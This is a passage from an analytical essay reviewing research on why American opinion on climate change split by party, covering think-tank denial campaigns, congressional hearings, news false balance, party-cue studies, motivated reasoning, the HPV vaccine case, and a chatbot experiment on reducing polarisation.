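In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) measured how the think tanks' campaign grew. They listed 30 influential conservative think tanks, 26 of which had websites, and searched those sites for documents on global warming written between 1990 and 1997. They found 278 documents from 14 of the think tanks, and obtained and read 224 of them.

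Only 27 of the 224 documents dated from before 1996. Another 31 appeared in 1996 and 166 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. Of the 27 early documents, 23 were books, chapters or long policy studies, and the Marshall Institute was the most notable producer. In 1996 and 1997, 45% of the documents were press releases or opinion articles, which journalists and politicians could use quickly.

In 71% of the documents, the writers called the evidence for warming weak or wrong, and in 62% they argued that climate policies would do more harm than good. Many documents contained both arguments. Some writers also attacked researchers' honesty, with 13% of the documents dismissing mainstream climate research as "junk science".

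The count probably exaggerates the growth. McCright and Dunlap searched the websites in April 1998, and few organisations had a website in the early 1990s, so a think tank might later have posted an old book but not an old press release. Still, the increase from 31 documents to 166 in one year is too large to dismiss, and it came just before governments negotiated binding limits.

The same organisations were also linked to books published over a longer period. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The organisation of denial*, examined 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that denied the seriousness of environmental problems. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of research on climate denial, reports that 130 of them (92%) had links to conservative think tanks. Readers might have taken these books for the work of independent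 critics. But a link does not show that the think tank recruited the author, since sceptical writers may have sought out organisations that agreed with them.

Later researchers used computers to sort much larger collections. *Foundations of climate change denial* (Jacques and Dunlap, 2025) reviews this work and describes a study of 255,499 documents that think tanks and sceptical blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Over time the think tanks focused more on the claim that climate policies would not work, while their denials that warming was happening, human-caused or harmful held steady or declined slightly. The think tanks have thus moved partway back to arguing over remedies.

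### Two sides in Congress

Unlike a think tank, the majority party in Congress can call hearings and choose the witnesses. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, Representative Dana Rohrabacher arranged three hearings into whether political pressure had distorted research on ozone depletion, global warming and dioxins.

Only seven years after the Senate approved the treaty to protect the ozone layer by 83 votes to 0, the Republican John Doolittle said at the ozone hearing that there was no established consensus about the problem. When the Democrat Lynn Rivers asked which peer-reviewed publications he had consulted, Doolittle was able to cite Fred Singer, a sceptical scientist who was about to testify. Rivers objected that Singer did not publish in peer-reviewed journals, and Doolittle declined to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". The hearings led to no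 formal action against any scientist.

To see whether such hearings were typical, McCright and Dunlap classified all 287 testimonies at the 37 main congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. They followed five prominent sceptics: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Singer. All except Balling were fellows of at least one conservative think tank. McCright and Dunlap grouped the five with industry representatives and think-tank fellows as allies of industry. They counted other natural scientists separately, excluding those who testified as government administrators or for environmental groups.

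| Testimonies | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All witnesses | 71 | 26 |
| Other natural scientists | 34 | 1 |
| Allies of industry | 8 | 14 |
| The five sceptics (included among the allies) | 2 | 1 |

McCright and Dunlap conclude that the sceptics became far more visible after the Republican victory, and that from 1995 they testified about as often as other natural scientists. But the numbers are very small, and in 1997 each group testified only once. The five sceptics testified seven times in the five years before Republicans took over and six times in the three years after, a modest increase in the yearly rate. The larger change was that other scientists almost disappeared from the hearings and industry representatives replaced them. This also favoured opponents of climate policy, but with so few scientists testifying, the hearings do not look much like a debate between rival scientists.

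Think tanks also took sceptics directly to politicians. In 1997 the National Center for Policy Analysis held a press conference with Balling for members of the House and another with Baliunas for senators. The year before, the Competitive Enterprise Institute had published an environmental briefing book for congressional candidates.

### Corporate funding and shared language

In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), the sociologist Justin Farrell looked for a connection between corporate money and influence. He mapped 164 organisations that had promoted sceptical views and 4,556 people with ties to them, such as board members. He used tax records to identify which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013. These organisations were more central to the network, meaning that they more often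 lay on the shortest path between two other organisations.

Farrell then compared the organisations' 40,785 texts on climate change with texts from three newspapers, American presidents and the floor of Congress. The method represents each text as a list of numbers based on the words in it, and measures how similar two lists are:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the matching numbers multiplied together and added up, and the bottom adjusts for how large the numbers in each list are. If one text uses "uncertain" three times and "cost" once, and another uses "uncertain" once and "cost" three times, the score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1. Farrell's version also accounts for words that tend to occur together.

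On average, the sceptical texts became more similar to newspaper coverage and to presidents' statements over the period. Texts from organisations funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations resembled newspaper coverage more than other organisations' texts did, even after Farrell allowed for each organisation's type, age, assets and position in the network. The amount of corporate money made no detectable difference to an organisation's position in the network. In a related study, summarised by the World Economic Forum (2015), Farrell found that several themes grew more common in the texts of corporate-funded groups, including the idea that climate change is a natural cycle.

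Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. A journalist rebutting a sceptical claim uses many of the same words as the person who made it, and anyone writing about Kyoto in 1997 would have mentioned treaties and costs. Companies may also have chosen to fund organisations that were already prominent.

Farrell found no clear increase in similarity to speeches in Congress, where McCright and Dunlap thought the think tanks had the most success. But the chart for Congress starts in 1997, so it would not show a change that came soon after the 1994 election.

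### How often deniers appeared in the news

Journalists often try to be fair by quoting both sides of a dispute. When nearly all the experts are on one side, this false balance makes a settled finding look like an open question. In the 1990s, oil companies, trade groups and their public relations firms exploited this habit by presenting sceptical scientists as the equals of mainstream ones, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Fossil Fuel Industry Got Media To Think Climate Change Was Debatable*.

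McCright and Dunlap compared how often seven large American newspapers cited the five sceptics and five leading climate scientists, including Hansen. In 1990 the climate scientists appeared in 33 articles and the sceptics in 10. In 1996 and 1997 the two groups appeared about equally often. This does not mean that sceptics received half of the coverage, because the comparison covers only ten people, and newspapers could choose from hundreds of mainstream scientists but only a handful of sceptics.

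The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured the coverage as a whole and summarised their results in the essay for The Breakthrough Institute. From 1984 to 2014, deniers appeared in at most 25% of news articles on climate change. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of Kyoto. About 8% of the articles the researchers read closely either treated doubts about the science as equal to the consensus or rejected the science more openly.

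Merkley and Stecula think earlier researchers found more false balance because some treated any mention of uncertainty as a distortion, although climate science contains real uncertainties, or counted opponents of a particular policy as deniers of the science. Merkley and Stecula also found that a dissenting expert challenged the mainstream in 17% of climate articles that featured an expert, but in roughly 40% of those on nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Americans divide much less by party over genetically modified food than over climate change, so false balance alone cannot create a partisan gap.

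George Marshall, an environmental campaigner unconnected to the institute of that name, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He argues that a quarter of the coverage is a lot of attention for people who reject established findings. He also objects to counting appearances as if they were equally persuasive, because a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who adds caveats to every claim.

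Marshall is right that appearances do not measure persuasion, but he offers no evidence of how much the deniers persuaded people. The 25% also includes articles in which a journalist quoted a denier only to show that the claim was false. Marshall does more damage to Merkley and Stecula's case by quoting a professional denier, who told him that while environmentalists wrote reports, the deniers had been "all across conservative talk radio". Newspaper and television coverage is poor evidence of what those listeners heard.

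A thirty-year average also hides how different coverage was in the late 1990s. Merkley and Stecula found that close to 45% of coverage emphasised scientific uncertainty during the Kyoto debate in 1997, compared with about 10% in 2014. Even if much of that uncertainty was real, readers saw it most often when the country was deciding whether to accept a treaty.

The advocacy group Public Citizen later reported a higher figure, finding that 40% of the articles it studied from 2017 balanced the scientific consensus against the position of a think tank that denied it. However, Public Citizen looked only at coverage that mentioned such think tanks, so its percentage can be high even if false balance was rare in climate news overall. The think tanks appeared on national television networks only 62 times in five years, about once a month. Ars Technica's *Climate* describes research by Rachel Wetts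 of Brown University suggesting that major newspapers still gave too much space to business interests and to people who reject climate science. *Steering the Climate Discourse* (2025) likewise concludes that the imbalance has shrunk but not disappeared.

### Influence on politicians and influence on voters

Merkley and Stecula accept that organised denial may have had an important effect on Republican politicians, but they doubt that it reached the public directly. McCright and Dunlap believe that the think tanks played a decisive part in keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, but concede that the think tanks' campaign did not significantly change public belief in global warming or support for the treaty.

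The partisan gap over whether warming had begun opened only after 1998, when the Kyoto campaign was over and deniers were becoming less common in the news. Rival experts therefore did not divide the public as soon as they appeared, though they could have influenced voters later and indirectly, through politicians or talk radio.

In a recent poll, only 53% of Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 25% said that scientists disagree a lot. Jacques and Dunlap attribute much of this misunderstanding to the lasting effect of organised denial. The poll cannot show where people got their impressions, though, and ordinary journalism may share the blame. Merkley and Stecula found that less than 40% of relevant coverage emphasised the scientific consensus.

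The case that the think tanks influenced politicians is stronger, since they dealt with politicians in person, but it is easy to overstate. The parties' voting records on the environment had begun to diverge long before most of the think tanks took up climate change in 1996. The Senate's unanimous resolution before Kyoto is also poor evidence of the think tanks' influence, since senators could object to the treaty's terms without doubting the science. AI Impacts is unsure whether the think tanks mostly led Republican members of Congress or followed them.

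Rival experts probably did more to change how Republicans defended their position than to create it. In McCright and Dunlap's account, Congress moved from asking what to do about global warming to asking whether it was a problem. By 2002 the White House had taken up the same doubts. A cabinet-level review of climate policy discussed only the gaps in the science and misrepresented a National Academy of Sciences report that the administration had requested.

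## How party signals in the news divide the public

Think tanks and industry groups may have persuaded politicians, but few voters read their reports. Many people knew too little about the climate to judge the evidence themselves. In a 1997 Pew survey cited by Guber, 38% of respondents picked an answer that described the greenhouse effect as a farming innovation or a type of building design, not as a threat to the environment. Someone who knows that little can still form an opinion by finding out what trusted politicians think.

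### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explains how political messages shape people's opinions. People first receive a message, which is more likely if they follow political news closely, and then accept or reject it. They tend to reject messages that conflict with their political loyalties, but only if they notice the conflict, and party cues help them notice. When an interviewer later asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

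Suppose politicians argue for a climate treaty, and 80% of attentive voters but only 20% of inattentive voters hear the argument. If leaders of both parties support the treaty, half of those who hear the argument might accept it. Then 40% of attentive voters and 10% of inattentive ones would accept it, whatever their party.

Now suppose that only Democrats argue for it. Democratic voters respond as before. Attentive Republicans recognise the argument as a Democratic one, and only 5% of those who hear it accept it, so it persuades 4% of all attentive Republicans. Inattentive Republicans are less likely to notice who is speaking, so suppose that 30% of those who hear the argument accept it. It then persuades 6% of all inattentive Republicans. The split between party leaders therefore produces a gap of 36 points between attentive Democrats and Republicans, but only 4 points between inattentive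 ones.

In this example, Republicans who reject the argument keep the opinion they already had. An out-party cue has a stronger effect because it pushes the other party's supporters away from the position endorsed. A Republican who hears a well-known Democrat endorse climate science becomes more doubtful about it. The gap between the parties can grow even if Republicans merely ignore Democrats, because Democrats become more concerned. But if Democrats' endorsements repel Republicans, Republican concern should also fall, unless something else is raising it.

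### Opinion before and after the Kyoto debate

The Clinton administration began its public campaign for the Kyoto treaty with a televised White House conference on October 6, 1997. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) interviewed 688 adults by telephone in the weeks before the conference and asked 725 other adults the same questions after the campaign, between December and February.

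News coverage of global warming surged between the surveys. The newspapers and television networks that Krosnick and colleagues searched carried 226 stories on it from July to September and 743 from October to December. The share of people who had thought about the subject at least a moderate amount rose from 54% to 65%.

National opinion hardly changed. Before the debate 77% of people thought the world had been warming, and afterwards 79% did. In both surveys, about a third expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem. In Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, the same researchers warned that looking only at such totals would lead to "exactly the wrong conclusion", because self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

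| Share who agree, before and after the debate | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, then 87% | 68%, then 69% | 5, then 18 |
| The world will warm if nothing is done | 75%, then 77% | 66%, then 55% | 9, then 22 |
| Government should limit businesses' air pollution | 88%, then 94% | 84%, then 80% | 4, then 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74%, then 84% | 67%, then 70% | 7, then 14 |

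Denial in the news is an unlikely explanation. From October to December, 79% of the television stories and 61% of the newspaper stories included someone saying that warming was real, while only 8% and 15%, respectively, included someone who doubted it. People also did not feel they knew more about the subject than before. Strong partisans seem to have responded more to who was making the case for the treaty than to anything new they had learned about the climate.

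However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The first survey included only 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans, and the second only 73 and 89. With groups this small, the margin of error for the change in each gap is 14 to 19 points, and none of the four changes is larger than its margin. All four gaps widened, but the same people answered all four questions, so the results are not independent.

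The surveys also had different respondents. Strong Democrats made up 17% of the first sample and 10% of the second, so the strong Democrats in the second may have been a more committed group, rather than similar people whose opinions had changed. The table gives only limited support to the idea of an out-party cue. Strong Republicans became clearly more doubtful about future warming, but they hardly changed their view of past warming and moved slightly towards the administration on foreign aid.

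Gallup's polling fits Zaller's model better, since Democrats and Republicans as a whole still agreed in 1998 about whether warming had begun. If strong partisans had moved apart by then, the division had started among the people most involved in politics and had not yet spread to other people.

### Who spoke about climate change in the news

Merkley and Stecula's essay for The Breakthrough Institute reports that politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate news coverage around the time of Kyoto and more than half of it in 2014. This was partly a general trend, because the share of all news stories that mentioned politicians rose from about a third in the late 1970s to two-thirds in 2016.

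Most of the politicians in climate stories were Democrats. At times, Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of the coverage, while the share featuring Republicans fell after 2001, eventually to below 10%. From the 1990s on, 90% to 100% of the Democrats' messages endorsed climate science or policies to limit warming.

Republicans' messages were less consistent. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20% of these messages cast doubt on the science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40% rejected either the science or policies to limit warming. But few stories featured Republicans by then, so only about 4% of stories would have carried such a message. A Republican following these outlets would mostly have heard Democrats calling for action.

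The best-known of those Democrats was Al Gore, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. In 2007 Gore featured in nearly a quarter of network television broadcasts about climate change and nearly one in five newspaper stories. On Fox News, which has a conservative audience, he featured in more than half. Around the time the film came out, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. Merkley and Stecula regard this as perhaps the clearest example of an out-party cue.

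In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tied the main scientific body in the field to a former Democratic presidential candidate. Some Republican politicians treated climate change as Gore's issue. Guber recounts that Senator Inhofe's family built an igloo after a snowstorm in 2010 and named it "Al Gore's New Home".

Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about the cause of warming in 2001, so Gore's film did not start the division. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of other news at the time. By making climate change more prominent, the film may have raised concern among Democrats even if it put off Republicans. Democrats accounted for most of the widening in the gap between the parties from 1998 to 2008, which looks like voters following their own leaders. Gore may still have put off more Republicans than the small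 drop in Republican belief suggests, because growing evidence and heavier coverage might otherwise have made Republicans more concerned too.

### Did Democrats make Republicans more sceptical?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested for a backlash. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly measures of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001 to 2014. They then used a computer to count party cues and other possible influences in news coverage over the same periods.

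A simple version of this kind of analysis predicts Republican scepticism in one quarter, *S*ₜ, from conditions in the quarter before:

*S*ₜ = *a* + *bS*ₜ₋₁ + *cD*ₜ₋₁ + *dR*ₜ₋₁

Here *D* and *R* are the amounts of Democratic and Republican cues in the news. If *c* is positive, Republicans became more sceptical after quarters with many Democratic cues, allowing for how sceptical they already were. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican scepticism did tend to increase after Democratic cues.

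The order of events makes it less likely that scepticism caused the cues, but something else could have caused both. Democrats talk more about climate change when they are trying to pass a climate law. Industry groups and conservative broadcasters campaign against the law at the same time, and Republican voters hear them too. Researchers can control for these influences only if they have measured them, and they have just 56 quarters of data, covering 14 years, to separate the effects.

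A mention of Gore may also have conveyed a conservative's view rather than a Democrat's. When a Fox presenter mocked Gore, a count of Democrats in the news would include the story, but Republican viewers were hearing from someone on their own side. Some of what looks like Republicans reacting against Democrats may therefore be Republicans following conservative broadcasters.

For their second test, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They varied the party cues that participants saw, and Republicans reported more scepticism after seeing Democratic politicians endorse climate science. Because the researchers controlled who saw which cue, a recession or a lobbying campaign cannot explain the difference.

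The experiment shows that an out-party cue can occur, but not that it caused much of the national division. Merkley and Stecula's essay reports the direction of the effect but not its size. Some participants may have answered to show party loyalty, without changing what they believed. A single message in a survey is also very different from years of news. Repetition could strengthen the effect, but people outside a survey ignore much of the news and forget a lot of the rest.

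Other experiments suggest that most news has little immediate effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, finds that most people barely change their policy views after seeing party cues in real news. Beliefs about a scientific question may respond differently, but the finding gives reason to doubt that each appearance by Gore drove many Republicans away. If cues did divide the public, they probably did so through repetition over many years, which experiments rarely test.

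### Climate change compared with evolution

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) tests the influence of politicians by comparing climate change with evolution, which many American conservatives also reject but politicians discuss less. The amount of political news conservatives received was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution.

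This helps rule out the idea that conservatives who follow the news are simply more hostile to science, since they would then also be more likely to reject evolution. Tesler found further support in comparisons across periods and countries and in an experiment. In each, public opinion on warming changed with the amount of ideological rhetoric people encountered.

The comparison is imperfect because many people learn what to think about evolution at church or at home, long before they follow politics. It also does not show which politicians mattered, since attentive conservatives hear more from Republicans and conservative commentators as well as from Democrats. Tesler's results therefore support Zaller's model more clearly than they support the idea of a backlash against Democrats.

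*Elite Cues, Media Coverage, and Public Concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) examined the role of the news in American opinion on climate change from 2001 to 2013. It used path analysis, which estimates several linked relationships at once. For example, politicians' statements can affect public concern both directly and by generating news coverage. A study that treats politicians and coverage as competing explanations may credit the media with an effect that politicians started. But researchers using path analysis have to decide in advance which influences can affect which others, and a measure of national concern cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

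### Social pressure as an alternative

*The role of news and social pressure in shaping U.S. public opinion* (Ikefuji, Magnus and Wang, 2025) uses data from 1990 to 2024 and finds that social pressure affects opinion on climate change much more than news does. This seems to contradict the research on party cues.

They do not measure pressure from friends or neighbours, however. They infer it from how similar the people in each county are:

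social pressure = 1 − (2 × race + 6 × education + 5 × age + politics) / 14

Each term in the brackets is a diversity score from 0 to 1. For race, education and age, the score is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. The politics score is highest where the vote is evenly split. A county where people are alike therefore counts as having high social pressure, and in the model, higher pressure is associated with less concern about climate change.

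The comparison with news favors social pressure, because Ikefuji and colleagues based the weights in the formula on how strongly each kind of diversity predicted opinion in the same data. They had no polls for individual counties, so they fitted the model to national opinion. At the national level, several of the diversity scores are almost perfectly correlated, which makes them hard to distinguish from any other slow change over 35 years.

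The model represents news with two imaginary television stations, one Democratic and one Republican. Ikefuji and colleagues chose rules for which stories each station would broadcast and assumed that everyone in a county watches the station that matches the county's politics. They did not record which politicians appeared in the stories. The speaker's party could matter a great deal even if the amount of news matters little, so the results don't show whether party cues work.

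In one simulation, where only the Republican station exists, concern in Democratic counties rises by about half a point. This probably results from the model's rules rather than a backlash, because the Republican station carries fewer but more important stories, and the model links concern to the average importance of the stories people see.

Concern was lower when unemployment was higher, a more reliable result that held in every reported version of the model. Unemployment peaked in 2009, just as Obama and Democrats in Congress were pressing for a climate law. The recession may therefore have caused some of the scepticism that followed Democratic cues in those years of Merkley and Stecula's time series.

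### The cost of a champion

There is good evidence that voters take their views on climate change from political leaders. The evidence that Democrats pushed Republicans away is weaker, though the experiment makes it plausible. If they did, a cause can lose support in one party when a prominent member of the other champions it.

That can happen even when the champion increases total support. Suppose the parties are equal in size, and a politician's endorsement raises support by 10 points in their own party and lowers it by 4 in the other. Overall support rises by 3 points, but the gap between the parties widens by 14. Some campaigners argue that a popular cause should accept this trade-off. It is worse for a cause that needs votes from both parties, or laws that will survive a change of government.

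Merkley and Stecula recommend giving more attention to Republicans who accept climate science, and cite an experiment in which statements by such politicians reduced denial among Republicans. Zaller's model supports this, since voters have less reason to reject a message from their own side. But campaigners need Republicans who are willing to speak. Guber recounts that when Mitt Romney, the party's 2012 presidential candidate, accepted the basic science at a New Hampshire town hall, the response included warnings of "political suicide".

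## Why people adopt their group's position, and how chance can decide it

Ordinary voters who disagree with their party about climate change can lose standing among friends and colleagues, though they do not risk losing an election, as Romney did. Some researchers think this social risk is an important reason people take their group's side even on questions of fact.

### What a voter gains from agreeing with friends

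Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, explain why favouring evidence for one's own group's view (identity-protective reasoning) could serve a person's interests. One person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can strongly affect how other people treat them. Colleagues may keep their distance from a refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about warming, or from an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax.

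Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and a better climate policy would be worth $10,000 to them. Voting for that policy is then worth a tenth of a cent ($10,000 ÷ 10,000,000), and avoiding almost any quarrel with a friend is worth more. But if the voter also cares about 300 million other people, and the policy is worth as much to each of them, the vote is worth about $300,000. The argument therefore works best for people who think mainly of themselves. Kahan and colleagues think people unconsciously look for information that supports their group's values, and believe it more readily, without doing any such arithmetic.

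To test the idea, researchers asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and grouped them by values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike interference with individual choices, gave an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective help for people in need, gave 7.4. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned towards one party, yet the gap between the groups was larger than party and ideology alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

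Kahan and colleagues found that egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists disagreed most about climate change among people who understood science and numbers best. If the groups disagreed because they knew too little, these people should have been closer together. The study measured understanding with true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and with mathematical word problems. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap in opinions on nuclear power was also widest among the people with the highest scores.

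These correlations are so small that the scores account for only about 1% of the variation in concern within each group. The survey is good evidence that knowledge does not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it. People who do well on such tests may also follow politics more closely, which could itself widen the gap, since attentive voters divide the most in Zaller's model.

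### Skill with numbers

Kahan and other researchers later looked for the same effect in an experiment that *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) describes and repeats. Participants saw a table of results from a study of either gun control or a skin cream, and had to work out what it showed. The numbers were easy to misread. For example, if crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned carrying handguns and in 80 of 100 that did not, the ban seems to have worked because 200 is more than 80. But crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 80% of those without one.

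In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers read the table correctly more often than others if it was about skin cream or if the right answer suited their politics. They did no better than others when the right answer went against their politics. The finding became famous because it implied that teaching people to reason better could deepen political divisions.

Most attempts to reproduce this result have failed. Stagnaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, and added tables on health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Skill with numbers helped people find the right answer just as much when that answer was unwelcome. Stagnaro and colleagues also list one earlier team that reproduced the original result, in Australia, six that failed to and three with mixed results. Two other experiments, *Motivated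 reasoning about climate change* and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found no clear sign that skill with numbers increases political bias, although neither could rule it out.

The bias itself still appeared in the 2023 study. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it suited their politics, however good they were with numbers. Better reasoning does not seem to make people more partisan, but it does not remove the bias either.

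### Bias or different starting beliefs

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection in 2019. People who are sincerely trying to be accurate can also respond to the same evidence in opposite ways, if they start with different beliefs or trust different sources. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

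Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that humans are the main cause of warming, and both read a report by climate scientists that blames humans. The first person trusts scientists and thinks they would write such a report 90% of the time if humans were the main cause and 10% of the time if they were not. After reading it, this person thinks there is a 90% chance that humans are the main cause. The second person thinks scientists would write the report 90% of the time either way, because their grants depend on it, and so stays at 50%. The two now disagree, although neither considered what their friends believe.

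Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked Americans to judge arguments for and against human-caused warming. To limit careful thought, they had some participants memorise a pattern of dots first and then answer within 28 seconds. Participants without these constraints made judgments that fitted better with what they already believed about climate change. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, thinking longer did not increase the influence of party, as it should have if people use careful thought to defend their party.

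Group loyalty may still matter, because people may have got their earlier beliefs from their party. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about each topic, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so some bias towards one's own side seems real. But asking people what they believe does not measure how much they trust a particular source, so part of the remaining 8.1 points could still come from honest distrust.

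Both explanations predict that the source of a claim matters, but they differ on the effect of accurate information from outside a person's own group. Bago and colleagues think such information may change minds in the long run, whereas Kahan and colleagues expect it to have little effect as long as accepting it looks like disloyalty to the group.

### Two vaccines

Most scientific findings never become a test of group loyalty. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, Kahan (2013) investigates why by comparing two vaccines that American health officials recommended for children, one against hepatitis B and the other against human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix.

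The hepatitis B vaccine caused no political dispute. After federal officials recommended it for all children in the 1990s, state health boards added it to the vaccines required for school. Legislatures had long ago given the boards that power, and few people outside public health paid attention. Parents heard about the vaccine from their doctors.

The HPV vaccine was introduced differently. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the difference to decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. The company applied for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Only women were known to face a serious enough risk, so in 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine for females only, and officials recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Merck then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require it for school. It worked through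 Women in Government, a group that conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion.

Merck also agreed to give money to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered girls to be vaccinated, but journalists discovered the contributions and the legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot. Support from a politician on the sceptical side evidently does little good if he seems to have been paid for it. Dozens of states considered requiring the vaccine, but only the legislature of Virginia, where Merck had agreed to open a factory, did so.

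Conservative religious groups had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine as long as legislatures did not make it compulsory. Experiments that Kahan and Landrum describe also suggest that the dispute was avoidable. People with opposing values moved further apart after reading balanced information about the vaccine, but both groups gave great weight to the views of public health experts. When both groups formed the same impression of what experts thought, the disagreement disappeared.

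By 2013, 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV vaccinations. Hepatitis B vaccine coverage had stayed at about 90% while legislatures argued over the HPV vaccine. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of the controversy. States across the country required the hepatitis B vaccine for school, which raises coverage whatever parents think of it, and regulators did not approve the HPV vaccine for boys until 2009. Doctors also began giving the hepatitis B vaccine to infants, so parents had less reason to connect it with teenage sex.

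Avoiding the dispute might also have harmed girls. Kahan estimates that without the fast track, the vaccine would have been approved for both sexes three years later, but girls would have gone unprotected in the meantime. The case against the lobbying campaign is stronger than the case against the fast track, because private insurance and public programmes could have made the vaccine available immediately without new laws. Health boards could then have added it to their lists later, as Rhode Island's officials did in 2015.

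### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, propose that people doubt a problem exists when they dislike the usual remedy for it. This may help explain why Republicans came to dispute climate science instead of arguing only about the cost of acting on it. Similarly, the objection to the HPV vaccine was partly an objection to making it compulsory.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that the world would warm by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market one, such as innovation in green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about the regulatory remedy believed that temperatures would rise by at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about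 the free-market one. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Liberals reacted the same way when they disliked the proposed solution. In an experiment on violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such crimes happen if the solution was to loosen gun laws. This counts against the idea that only conservatives dismiss inconvenient facts.

The 33-point difference is an imprecise estimate because the samples were small. The university reports that its experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, from both parties. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the margin of error for the difference would be around 20 points. The effect could therefore be much smaller than 33 points, and the researchers called for larger samples.

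Americans associate carbon taxes with Democrats, so Republicans who saw one may also have distrusted the temperature estimate because it seemed to come from the other party. In that case the experiment measured reactions to a party cue as much as dislike of regulation. Solution aversion also fits poorly with Pew's finding that many Republicans favour joint international action on climate change even though they do not blame it mainly on people. Solution aversion probably explains some of the disbelief, most plausibly among people who care strongly about limited government.

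### When someone breaks the pattern

If an opinion signals party membership, meeting people whose opinions don't match their party should weaken that signal. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,983 American adults. Each participant chose a political issue, wrote down their view on it and discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed with the participant.

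Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100. Before the conversations, they rated their own party 47.5 points higher on average. After talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, this gap was 5.3 points smaller than among people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. They also saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the two gaps by less, 3.1 and 4.6 points, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own party and saw its views as further from their own.

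The participants' own opinions hardly changed. This suggests that people may not reconsider an opinion once they stop associating it with their party, though a few minutes of conversation is a weak test. Nearly all the effects had also disappeared when the researchers questioned people again at least four weeks later. Participants enjoyed these conversations less than ones with a chatbot that shared their party and their view, so few would be likely to seek them out.

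Some of the increased warmth may be a response to the chatbot's politeness. A chatbot from the other party reduced the difference in warmth by 3 points even when it disagreed with participants, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told it to stay civil.

### Twenty issues in ten worlds

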